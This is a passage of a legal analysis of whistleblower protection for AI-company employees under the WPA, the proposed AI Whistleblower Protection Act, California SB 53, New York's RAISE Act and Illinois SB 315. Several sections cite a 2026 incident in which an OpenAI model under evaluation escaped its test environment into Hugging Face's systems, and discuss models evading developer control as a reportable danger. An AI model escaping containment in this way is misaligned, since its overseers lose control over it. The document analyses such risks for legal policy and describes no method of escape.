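Many of the harms that worry AI employees have never happened. Under the *Chambers* opinions, a warning about such a harm can still be protected, but without a record of past harm, the employee must explain in detail how the harm would come about. For example, an employee who had warned that "a model might escape" before the OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems would have been describing an ill-defined peril. She would have had a much better claim if she had explained which tests gave the model hacking tools,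 how the environment connected to the internet, and what the model had done on earlier attempts.

Not knowing how likely a harm is differs from knowing that it is unlikely. Evaluators can often explain exactly how a model defeats a safeguard even when they can't estimate how many people will try to use it that way. If "specific" required a number, almost no report about a new technology would qualify. The armour designer's report would have failed too, since nothing in the account of his case suggests that he calculated how many soldiers would meet a mine. It makes more sense to require a specific mechanism: which system, what it does, and how people could get hurt.

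Disclosures about delayed harm are harder to protect because the second factor counts against them. But the statute protects disclosures of a danger, and a danger can exist long before anyone is injured. One federal employee reported arsenic in well water, which typically makes people ill only after they drink it for years. In a case later reviewed by the MSPB, an administrative judge found the report protected. However, he described it as asserting either a violation of law or a danger, so the ruling doesn't show that the danger alone was enough. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model creates a similar danger. An attack using the model may be years away, but the company cannot recall the files, and a warning is useful only if it comes early.

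The same distinction limits what the test protects. An employee who predicts that next year's model will be able to design weapons is reporting a danger that does not exist yet, so she would lose under the rule drawn from Herman's case. Bullock and Arnold expect that the AWPA, which borrows the WPA's phrase, will probably not protect fears of "highly speculative future harms". This leaves out part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. The omission is tolerable if the company has not yet built the system, because employees will have time to report the danger once it exists. It is more serious if development is so fast that a model is finished within weeks of a credible forecast.

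Experts disagree about many AI risks, especially whether a model could escape human control, so a company can usually find a respected researcher who thinks its model is safe. But the Federal Circuit rejected the idea that a danger must be beyond reasonable debate. It protected Chambers because her belief was reasonable, and her expertise in public safety counted in her favour. The same reasoning should protect a safety researcher who has run the tests herself. Disagreement would weaken her claim more if it concerned the basic facts, for example if colleagues had repeated the test and got a harmless result.

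Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by dropping the word "specific". Bullock and Arnold quote a 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected reports of activities that "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security", and the federal railroad statute's phrase "hazardous safety or security condition" also omits the word. An AI employee could meet either standard more easily. But "specific" distinguishes the reactor engineer from the employee who thinks her agency should do more, and employers can fairly ask for that distinction. Keeping the word and defining it by mechanism seems better than removing it.

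### The AWPA's extra words

Unlike the WPA, the U.S. Senate text of the AWPA protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. That requirement narrows protection. However, the danger need only be one that AI "may pose", which is looser than the Illinois statute's "poses" and should help with uncertain harms.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. They also fear that a company could defend itself by citing any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, as a response and arguing that the employee had therefore reported no violation. Courts might need years to settle the meaning, and until then the first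 whistleblowers would not know whether the law protected them.

The objection is sound but overstated, because the bill also protects information about "any conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation. An employee therefore needs only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate. If the company adds a filter after a bad test result, and the model still gives the dangerous answer when she reruns the test, she has good grounds for that belief even if a court later decides that the filter was adequate. If courts follow the approach they use under the WPA, they will judge her belief by the facts she knew or could readily have found out, so the company could not easily win by revealing in court a safeguard it had hidden from her.

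Under the reply, she must still reasonably believe two things, and the second can be difficult. An engineer who tests models may know a lot about a danger but very little about what executives, lawyers and the security team are doing about it. If her manager tells her that "people are looking into it", she has to guess how long it is reasonable to wait. Under the WPA's wording, she could report the danger straight away.

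The extra words probably make little difference for report A. The company had the test results and released the model anyway, and an employee could reasonably regard that as a failure to respond. The case would be harder to decide if the company had released the model with safeguards that most of its staff thought adequate.

### The first warning

The bill's wording does the most harm when an employee reports a danger just as her employer would want. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that an unreleased model gives effective help with biological weapons. Nobody else knows. She emails her supervisor at once, and on Tuesday the company fires her because it does not want a written record of the result. The AWPA protects reports to supervisors, but read literally, it does not protect her email, because the company had not yet failed to respond to the danger when she sent it.

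The company responded very badly to the danger by firing the evaluator, but her email came before the firing and so cannot have reported it. She might have a stronger argument if the company had already failed to respond, for example by ignoring similar results in a previous model or scheduling the launch without leaving time for safety tests. Prost notes that under federal employment law, an employee need only reasonably believe that a violation of law is imminent. If the supervisor had already said that the launch would go ahead whatever the tests found, the evaluator could argue that she was reporting an imminent failure. However, the WPA protects information that "evidences" wrongdoing, while the AWPA refers to conduct that "constitutes" it, which fits a future failure less well.

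A court might also be persuaded by the bill's purpose, since Congress would be unlikely to protect internal reports but exclude the first report of a danger. But the evaluator could easily lose, because judges cannot ignore the bill's wording, and the internal channel would still have a use under the literal reading. It would protect employees who complain that the company has ignored a known danger.

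A careful lawyer would tell her to write the email as a complaint, saying that the launch is on Thursday, the model has no safeguard against this, and the company is not dealing with it. Most evaluators will not have a lawyer's help when they write up a test. Reporting such results is their job, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers may already argue that these routine reports are not whistleblowing. The AWPA's wording would give employers another argument against these evaluators.

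Deleting the words, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would protect the evaluator's email. Keeping them has a benefit, though Gitau and colleagues see no clear one. Frontier developers look for dangerous capabilities in their models so that they can deal with them before release. Without the words, an employee could take confidential results to a government agency while the company was handling the problem well. That drawback seems small when the recipient is an official who can keep the information secret, and the agency may want to know about the capability anyway.

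If Congress considers this drawback too serious, it can give companies a chance to respond through a separate rule, rather than through the definition of a protected disclosure. New York has such a rule. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious. A rule like this would delay some outside reports, but it would not give companies grounds to claim that an employee's first warning to her own supervisor came too early to be protected.

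## Laws that protect only reports of catastrophic risk

Some AI statutes protect a report of danger only if the possible harm meets a catastrophe threshold, which is a minimum number of deaths or injuries or a minimum dollar amount of damage. These statutes do not protect a report of smaller harm, even if that harm is certain. California set such a threshold in SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and Illinois has since copied it.

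### What SB 53 protects

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a catastrophic risk, and through it a "specific and substantial danger" to the public's health or safety. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

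A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
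- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form outside an AI model. A company could use that last exclusion against report A, about the model that helps with biological weapons, by pointing to textbooks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) suggests an answer. A search engine might lead someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine those facts and guide the user through making a pathogen.

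Under SB 53, the danger an employee reports must be a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, as well as catastrophic in scale. If a model could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone, the risk would be catastrophic by definition because the loss would exceed $1 billion, but it is hard to call it a danger to public health or safety. Read literally, SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports it as a danger.

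A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. An evaluator who tests whether models help with weapons clearly qualifies, but an engineer who works on training speed and comes across the evaluator's results in a shared folder probably does not. Gantt finds it unclear which employees are covered, and the company has some influence over this because it assigns the responsibilities.

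Employees outside the definition keep their rights under Labor Code section 1102.5, so the training engineer would still be protected if she reported a violation of SB 53, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law, however large. Whether California protects report A therefore depends partly on the employee's job.

### How the bill changed

Some changes to SB 53 made it broader. The early version described by the Institute for Law & AI required a risk to more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered that number to 50. The only other reports the early version protected were those of false or misleading statements about how the company managed such risks. The enacted law protects reports of any violation of SB 53.

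Other changes narrowed it. In the Institute's summary of the early version, a cyberattack was a separate pathway to harm. The final text counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore might not protect an employee who warns that criminals could use a model, step by step, to attack a power grid, because the criminals would be overseeing the attack.

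The early bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Lawmakers removed contractors late in the process, and the Assembly committee's analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". According to the analysis, the removal left outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection. Companies hire both groups to find dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

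The committee's analysis does not identify who asked for the removal. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. These three groups attacked the whistleblower section in a joint letter, but the parts of the letter included in the analysis do not mention contractors.

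The three groups argued that existing law was enough. They wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, among other federal laws, already protects employees who report safety violations or substantial and specific dangers to public health. Sarbanes-Oxley is a securities law and does not cover such reports. The groups were right that section 1102.5 covers AI companies, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

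### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as introduced, protected employees and contractors who reported safety risks. An amendment removed the protection. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said New York Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

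In September 2025, the California committee's analysis still described the RAISE Act as protecting whistleblowers, but the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not protect them. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk only to set developers' duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

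Bores's explanation is sound. The danger test in section 740 of the Labor Law doesn't require a minimum number of victims or limit the danger to listed pathways. Section 740 also covers violations, so from January it should protect an employee who makes report C about a large developer. New York employees are better off with this general law than with a copy of SB 53 in its place. But their protection is less clear, because an engineer who reads the RAISE Act will find nothing in it about protecting her job.

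Illinois copied SB 53's whistleblower wording almost exactly in SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The whistleblower section takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later. So until 2028, an employee who makes report C will not be reporting a breach of the Illinois act.

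The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts only risks from frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them, while the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 also counts risks from a frontier developer's smaller models. More importantly, Illinois left out SB 53's remedies. In California, an employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry civil penalties.

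This would give the section almost no effect if Illinois had no other whistleblower law. But employees can sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which has its own danger test. SB 315 preserves that act and adds a ban on retaliation for reporting a violation of the new AI law. An Illinois employee who can use either law is better off relying on the general act, which also doesn't require her to show that her job includes responsibility for safety risks.

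The same threshold therefore does much more harm in California than in Illinois. Illinois also has a general whistleblower statute with a danger test, so the threshold limits only an additional protection. California has no such general test for private employees. If they report a danger that falls short of SB 53's definition, neither of the state's whistleblower statutes protects them unless the company also broke a law.

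### Forty deaths or ten thousand

A catastrophe threshold is based on the scale of a possible disaster, not its probability. Suppose two evaluators each report that their company has lawfully released a model that helps people make chemical weapons. One has strong evidence of a 95% chance of an attack that would kill 40 people and seriously injure very few others. The other has equally strong evidence of a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 10,000.

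The expected toll is 38 deaths in the 40-death case (0.95 × 40) and 100 in the 10,000-death case (0.01 × 10,000). Both risks are serious enough that a government would want to know about them. In both of the table's cases, the evaluator is a covered employee and the company has not broken any law.

| Definition | 95% chance of 40 deaths | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected, too few victims | Probably protected, if 1% is a "material" risk |
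| Illinois SB 315, AI section | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE Act | No whistleblower provision | No whistleblower provision |
| General danger test (New York, Illinois, federal employees) | Protected | Uncertain, since a court may call the harm improbable |
| AWPA | Protected, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Uncertain, for the same reason, and with the same condition |
| California section 1102.5 | Not protected, no violation | Not protected, no violation |

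SB 53 and the general danger test can thus lead to opposite results. Under SB 53, the evaluator who is almost sure that 40 people will die has no protection, and more evidence would not help her. The danger test easily protects her, but a judge who insists on likelihood might reject the 10,000-death report. Probability also matters under SB 53, because the risk must be foreseeable and material, but the law doesn't define "material". A company could argue that a 1% risk is too low to be material, or too low to be a "specific and substantial danger".

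The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count together, which makes the threshold a little lower than it first appears. Forty deaths and 15 serious injuries would be enough, and an attack that kills 40 people will often injure at least as many others.

The single-incident rule makes the minimum even harder to meet. If a model helped with 20 separate poisonings that killed ten people each, 200 people would die, but each incident would fall well below the minimum. An employee who could foresee the whole series would therefore have no "catastrophic risk" to report, as the law defines it.

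A legislature could avoid the reversal in the table by protecting a report if the harm is either likely or very large. Replacing the threshold with a minimum number of expected deaths would be worse, because a minimum of 50 would still exclude the 40-death report, and every employee would have to estimate a probability as well as a number of victims.

### Dangers outside the listed pathways

SB 53 does not protect report B, about a model that gives effective help with conventional explosives and attacks. Conventional explosives are not on the law's list of weapons, the model has not escaped anyone's control, and a human attacker, rather than the model, would commit the murders. The report would be unprotected even if the employee could show that a bombing would kill 500 people. If report A described a biological attack that would kill 60, SB 53 would probably cover it.

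The Institute for Law & AI used the explosives example to criticize the early bill. It thought the employee would probably lose even if the company had lied publicly about its test results. The enacted law is not much better on this point. It forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but a lie about explosives may concern neither. The employee might do better under section 1102.5 if the lie deceived customers or investors.

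If a law sets a minimum of more than 50 casualties, a list of weapons only excludes other ways of harming the same number of people. Biological and nuclear weapons can kill far more people than a conventional bomb, which is a reason to single them out, but the casualty minimum already accounts for scale.

The escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 raises the opposite problem. A warning about it would have fitted the pathway for models that evade their developer's control. But an employee who expected only an intrusion into one company's computers would have had no reason to predict more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger limb would not have protected her, even if she had predicted exactly what the model would do.

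Gantt gives the example of a report that chatbots can make users emotionally dependent and contribute to psychotic episodes. He thinks it would probably not meet SB 53's standard, which is consistent with the law's text. Even if thousands of people became ill, they would usually do so separately, so there would be no single incident. Encouraging a delusion also doesn't involve building a weapon or evading control, and it is not by itself one of the listed crimes. The researcher who studies these effects may not be a covered employee either, because her job concerns users' mental health.

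He is more confident about the AWPA, under which he thinks the report would "certainly" describe a substantial and specific danger to public health. Whether it would depends on what the employee reports. Evidence that a particular model reinforces delusions in long conversations, with records of users who needed treatment, should qualify if the company has failed to act on it. A general complaint that people spend too much time talking to chatbots looks more like a policy disagreement, and dependence without illness is a harder case than psychosis.

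### The dismissal of an OpenAI executive

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reported that she had opposed chief executive Sam Altman's plan, announced in October 2025, for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She was concerned about users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

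The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI dismissed the executive after a leave of absence. She called the allegation of sexual discrimination "absolutely false". OpenAI denied any link between the dismissal and her objections to adult mode, and said she had made valuable contributions. The public accounts do not establish who is right.

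Even if another executive could prove that her employer had fired her for raising the same concerns, she would have no claim under SB 53's protection for reports of danger, because sexual content that harms children is outside the pathways to catastrophic risk that the law lists, however grave the danger could be. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the product broke a law, such as one protecting minors online.

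She would have a better chance under a general danger test if she had something concrete to report, such as that the company's age check let most 13-year-olds through in a trial. The AWPA should protect her too if the company had scheduled the launch without fixing the check.

### The case for a threshold

AI researchers often disagree about whether an experiment is risky, and a law that protected every such opinion could turn ordinary research disputes into lawsuits. Protecting only reports of catastrophic risk keeps most of these disputes out of court and lets a company focus its manager training on a few extreme dangers.

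A numerical threshold reduces the number of claims but does not make the remaining ones easy to decide. The three trade groups asked for a "brightline threshold" when objecting to a bill that already contained the 50-person minimum. They called the bill's terms inherently subjective and preferred laws tied to illegal conduct. They had a point, because an employee must compare the 50-person minimum with an imprecise forecast.

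Narrow drafting may also help a bill pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI bill, in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI describes SB 53 as drafted to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of the new bill. SB 53 is now law in California, while the broader AWPA has not had a vote.

This is reasonable evidence for caution in drafting, but weaker evidence that the whistleblower section needed a threshold. In his veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, Newsom criticised how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate and did not object to its whistleblower provisions. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none before the late cuts. Illinois and New York also enacted their general danger tests without a threshold.

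A casualty minimum is a poor way to prevent leaks of trade secrets and hazardous information, although its supporters can argue that fewer protected reports mean fewer leaks. It protects an employee who reports that a model helps with biological weapons, even though that evidence may be the most hazardous of all. Yet it excludes an employee who reports that a chatbot worsens delusions, which would help no attacker. The Institute suggests protecting trade secrets by covering only reports made to a secure government office. That limits leaks directly and lets the law cover smaller dangers.

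### What an employee can work out before she speaks

The main objection to a threshold is that an employee has to apply it before she speaks, usually alone and with only part of the evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into hospital software without supervision. An attack that disabled one small clinic might kill nobody, but one that disabled a program shared by hundreds of hospitals could easily kill more than 50 people. The evaluator knows what the model did in the test, but she may not know how many hospitals use the program or how quickly they could switch to paper records.

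SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring only that the evaluator have reasonable cause for her belief. She does not have to prove that more than 50 people would die or provide a written calculation. Biological weapons easily meet the threshold, because almost any serious attack could kill more than 50 people. Cyberattacks are much harder to estimate, because the damage depends on systems that the evaluator has never seen.

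Even so, the company's lawyers can ask her why she expected 60 victims rather than 30. A cautious employee will foresee the question and may wait for better evidence or say nothing. Gantt expects uncertainty about coverage to deter many potential whistleblowers. A less cautious employee has a reason to exaggerate, because describing the worst imaginable attack improves her legal position. Neither response helps officials, who need an accurate account of what the model did.

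The definition makes more sense for developers' duties under SB 53. A company that writes a safety framework can hire epidemiologists, study past attacks and spend months deciding which risks are catastrophic. But California used almost the same definition to decide when an employee may safely warn the government. If legislators still want to limit which subjects are protected, they could list dangerous capabilities and drop the casualty estimate, so that an evaluator would need to know only what her tests had found. The list would have to be longer than California's to cover report B.

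## Security lapses and dangers to national security

The AWPA protects employees who report an "AI security vulnerability", which the U.S. Senate text defines as any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". That person could be a foreign government, a competitor or a lone hacker. For this kind of report, the employee does not need to estimate casualties, name a broken law or describe a danger.

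The bar for reporting a security lapse is low. An engineer who finds that any contractor's laptop can download the newest model's weights does not have to show that anyone has tried. Her first warning also qualifies, because the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" applies only to dangers.

Even the bill's supporters have paid little attention to this category. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, summarises it in one sentence and singles out the bill's other category, AI violations, as "particularly significant". The summary of amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose contains no changes to this category, although its definitions would benefit from some.

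### Which systems count

The lapse must expose "emerging artificial intelligence technology". The bill defines this as a system whose "performance, complexity, or autonomy" is comparable to or better than what people generally consider state-of-the-art at the time of the lapse. A system needs only one of the three qualities, and a model slightly behind the leader could qualify because its performance, complexity, or autonomy need only be "comparable".

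Some limit of this kind is necessary because the AWPA applies to almost every employer in the country. Without one, a shop assistant who reported a weak password on the shop's chatbot would count as an AI whistleblower. But whether a model falls within the bill's category depends on how it compares with its rivals on the day of the lapse, so it can drop out without becoming safer. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Once newer models are clearly better, a lapse that exposes the GPT-5.6 weights may no longer count, even though a thief would get the same files.

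An employee who reports poor security around an older model would have to rely on the bill's danger test. She would need to explain what a thief could do with the model and why the company's response was inadequate. If the lapse also broke export-control law, she could report it as a violation instead. (The Congressional Record describes a separate Senate bill, S. 1473, that would add protections and rewards for whistleblowers to the Export Control Reform Act.) A simple fix would be to count any model that was state-of-the-art when its developer finished training it. This would protect some reports about models that no longer matter much, but that seems a minor drawback.

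The bill also excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. A company would have only a weak argument that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is also a common commercial product of this kind, because AI is the whole of a chatbot but only a component of a word processor. A word processor with a frontier model built in is a harder case. The sensible reading excludes the word processor but not the model inside it, and Congress could add a few words to make that clear.

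### Lapses that are not theft

The definition covers only lapses that let someone acquire the technology. It does not cover a lapse that would let an intruder damage a model or secretly retrain it to obey him, unless he could also take a copy. It also does not clearly cover a model that escapes by itself. When the OpenAI model under evaluation reached Hugging Face's systems, containment failed, but nobody stole anything. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the incident as a possible "substantial and specific" danger, and an employee would probably have to report it under that category. She might also argue that a model able to leave its test environment could copy its weights somewhere an outsider would find them, but she may not be able to support that additional claim.

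The railroad wording that Bullock and Arnold cite, "hazardous safety or security conditions", does not have this gap. A signal box that a saboteur could enter is a security condition even if its equipment is old and it contains nothing worth stealing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the railroad statute and the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, which covers trucking, are among a group of laws that often direct an agency to set up a process for reporting "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities". The AWPA does not set up such a process.

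The railroad wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers only hazardous conditions. Under the AWPA, an AI engineer can report a security lapse, such as an unlocked door, without saying what would follow if someone exploited it. The best definition for AI would keep that advantage for theft and add tampering and escape, covering any lapse that could let someone take, alter or misuse a state-of-the-art model, or let the model leave the developer's control.

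### Report D

If the poorly secured weights in report D belong to a current frontier model, the AWPA would clearly protect the employee, and no other American law does so as simply.

In California, SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights. If a company falls below its own description, an employee who reports the weak security is reporting a violation, and section 1102.5 protects her. If the company described weak security in the first place, she probably has no violation to report. Under the general danger tests in New York and Illinois, she would have to explain how a theft would hurt people. She could do so if the model can help with biological weapons, since a thief who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, but a judge might call the harm speculative without evidence of a thief. Her position is good in Europe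 because the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models.

The AWPA would be less help to someone from an outside firm that the company had hired to test its defences. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent evaluation organisations work for those organisations, not for the developer whose conduct they want to report. The same is true of a security firm's staff. If the developer retaliated by shutting a tester out of its systems, the tester would probably have no claim against it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would also protect security testers.

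### The Aschenbrenner memo

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He said he shared the memo with members of the board after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

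The company said it fired Aschenbrenner over a leak. He said that he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security planning for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He also said the company told him that it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the memo.

OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised with the board or anyone else led to his dismissal. According to the New York Times, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of how its technology was designed, but did not reach the systems where the company keeps its models. A spokeswoman told the newspaper in July 2024 that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before the dismissed employee joined, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

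The AWPA did not exist then. Section 1102.5 would have helped him only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law, and it is hard to say which one. The AWPA would clearly cover the part of his memo about model weights. Its coverage of the part about algorithmic secrets is less certain, because the bill refers to acquiring an "artificial system" and a written description of a training method is not a system. Bullock and Arnold read the category as covering such secrets. That seems right, since a rival with the method and enough computing power could build the system and so acquire it by "other means". Still, the hacker in 2023 reportedly took design details and no model, so Congress should name training methods in the definition rather than leave the question to the courts.

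The bill would not protect Aschenbrenner for sending the document to outside researchers, because they are not among the recipients it covers. The dispute would then depend on why OpenAI fired him. He would have a strong case if he could prove what he says the company told him, unless OpenAI showed that it would have fired him for the document alone.

### What "national security" adds

The AWPA adds national security to the WPA's "public health or safety", which matters for thefts that would not directly injure anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it to read American diplomatic traffic, the result would be hard to describe as a danger to public health. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the issue a "national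 security imperative".

A court can look for an injury when the harm is to health or safety, but harm to national security can consist of a rival gaining an advantage, an ally losing trust or an enemy learning what a weapon can do. Judging how serious these harms are may require facts that only the government has, such as what the rival has already stolen.

People in government also disagree about what national security requires. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress in both parties objected sharply, and the administration rescinded the controls the same month. If an Anthropic engineer had told a senator that releasing the models endangered the country, and a colleague had told him that withdrawing them did, each could have cited officials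 who agreed.

The AWPA limits which dangers to national security count. The danger must be one that developing, deploying or using AI may pose, so a complaint that a company refuses to sell its model to the Pentagon doesn't qualify. The danger must also be "substantial and specific". Courts could ask for the same kind of mechanism as in a safety case, including who could obtain or do what, with which system, and how that would hurt the country. A report that a customer is a front for a foreign military, with details of what it asked the model to design, would meet that test, but "China will overtake us" would not. With these limits, the term "national security" is worth keeping, although judges will find it harder to apply than "safety".

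### Secrecy rules and the air marshal

Reports about national security are the most likely to contain official secrets. The WPA deals with this by not protecting public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law" or that reveal information, including classified information, that an executive order specifically requires the government to keep secret for defence or foreign affairs.

The leading case on security lapses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights against hijackings. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed him on a suspected al Qaeda plot to seize aircraft. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he was based. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save on hotels, and an agent in the inspector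 general's office told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress protested when the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

The TSA fired him in 2006, after discovering that he was the source. Its regulations prohibited the disclosure of "sensitive security information", an unclassified category that includes details of marshals' deployments. The government argued that the law had therefore specifically prohibited his disclosure.

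The justices rejected the argument by 7 votes to 2 (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, *Supreme Court Decision in DHS v. MacLean Upholds Whistleblower Protections*, 2015). Chief Justice Roberts noted that the WPA protects reports of a violation of any "law, rule, or regulation" but, in the same sentence, withdraws protection only for disclosures prohibited by "law". He inferred that Congress meant to leave regulations out of the exclusion. Otherwise an agency could escape the WPA by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The government also relied on the statute that told the TSA to make the regulations, but Roberts held that this statute gave the agency discretion to prohibit disclosures and did not itself prohibit any.

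The Court did not decide whether MacLean had revealed a substantial and specific danger, leaving that question to the lower tribunals. The government had warned that 60,000 TSA employees, most of whom lacked the full facts behind a security decision, would each be judging what to reveal. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the President. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought Congress had already prohibited such disclosures. She observed that Congress could avoid the same result in future by adding a few words to a statute, such as "and such disclosures are prohibited".

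### Protected routes for classified reports

A federal employee with classified evidence of wrongdoing still has some protection despite the two exclusions. They do not apply when she reports to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, to an agency's inspector general, or to an official whom the agency head has designated. The WPA also protects some classified reports to Congress, if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

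These provisions do not cover most intelligence staff, because Congress has exempted the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other agencies. In 1998 it created the "urgent concern" procedure for them, which contractors' employees can also use. An urgent concern includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely.

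The 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. Congress added a ban for intelligence employees in 2014 and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. The act's definition of an urgent concern can also keep a complaint from reaching Congress. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from the intelligence committees. Congress has since given inspectors general the authority to decide what is urgent. But the procedure would still usually not cover an engineer who reports poor security around a company's commercial model, because her report does not concern an intelligence activity.

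### AI companies that do classified work

The AWPA contains no clause on classified information. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information to a listed recipient, so any limits equivalent to the WPA's two exclusions must come from the word "lawful." That word excludes the obvious cases, such as an engineer who commits a crime by giving classified details to a Labor Department investigator who lacks a security clearance.

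The word "lawful" may also exclude too many disclosures. MacLean won because the WPA distinguishes laws from regulations. The AWPA draws no such distinction for disclosures, and its definition of violations refers to federal law "including rules and regulations". If the Commerce Department adopted a rule that barred developers' staff from discussing model security with anyone outside the department, an engineer who told a senator about a lapse would break the rule, and her employer could argue that her disclosure was not lawful. A court might well reject that argument for Roberts's reason, that an agency should not be able to cancel a whistleblower statute by regulation, but the engineer would find out only after losing her job.

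Congress should therefore specify in the bill that protection is unavailable only for disclosures of information that is classified under an executive order or that a statute itself specifically forbids the whistleblower to disclose. Agency rules and a company's own "confidential" stamp should not count. Neither exclusion should apply to a report made securely to an inspector general, a congressional intelligence committee or a supervisor with the right clearance. These routes should remain open under later secrecy laws unless Congress expressly closes them, because Congress could easily include Sotomayor's few extra words in a future statute on AI security.

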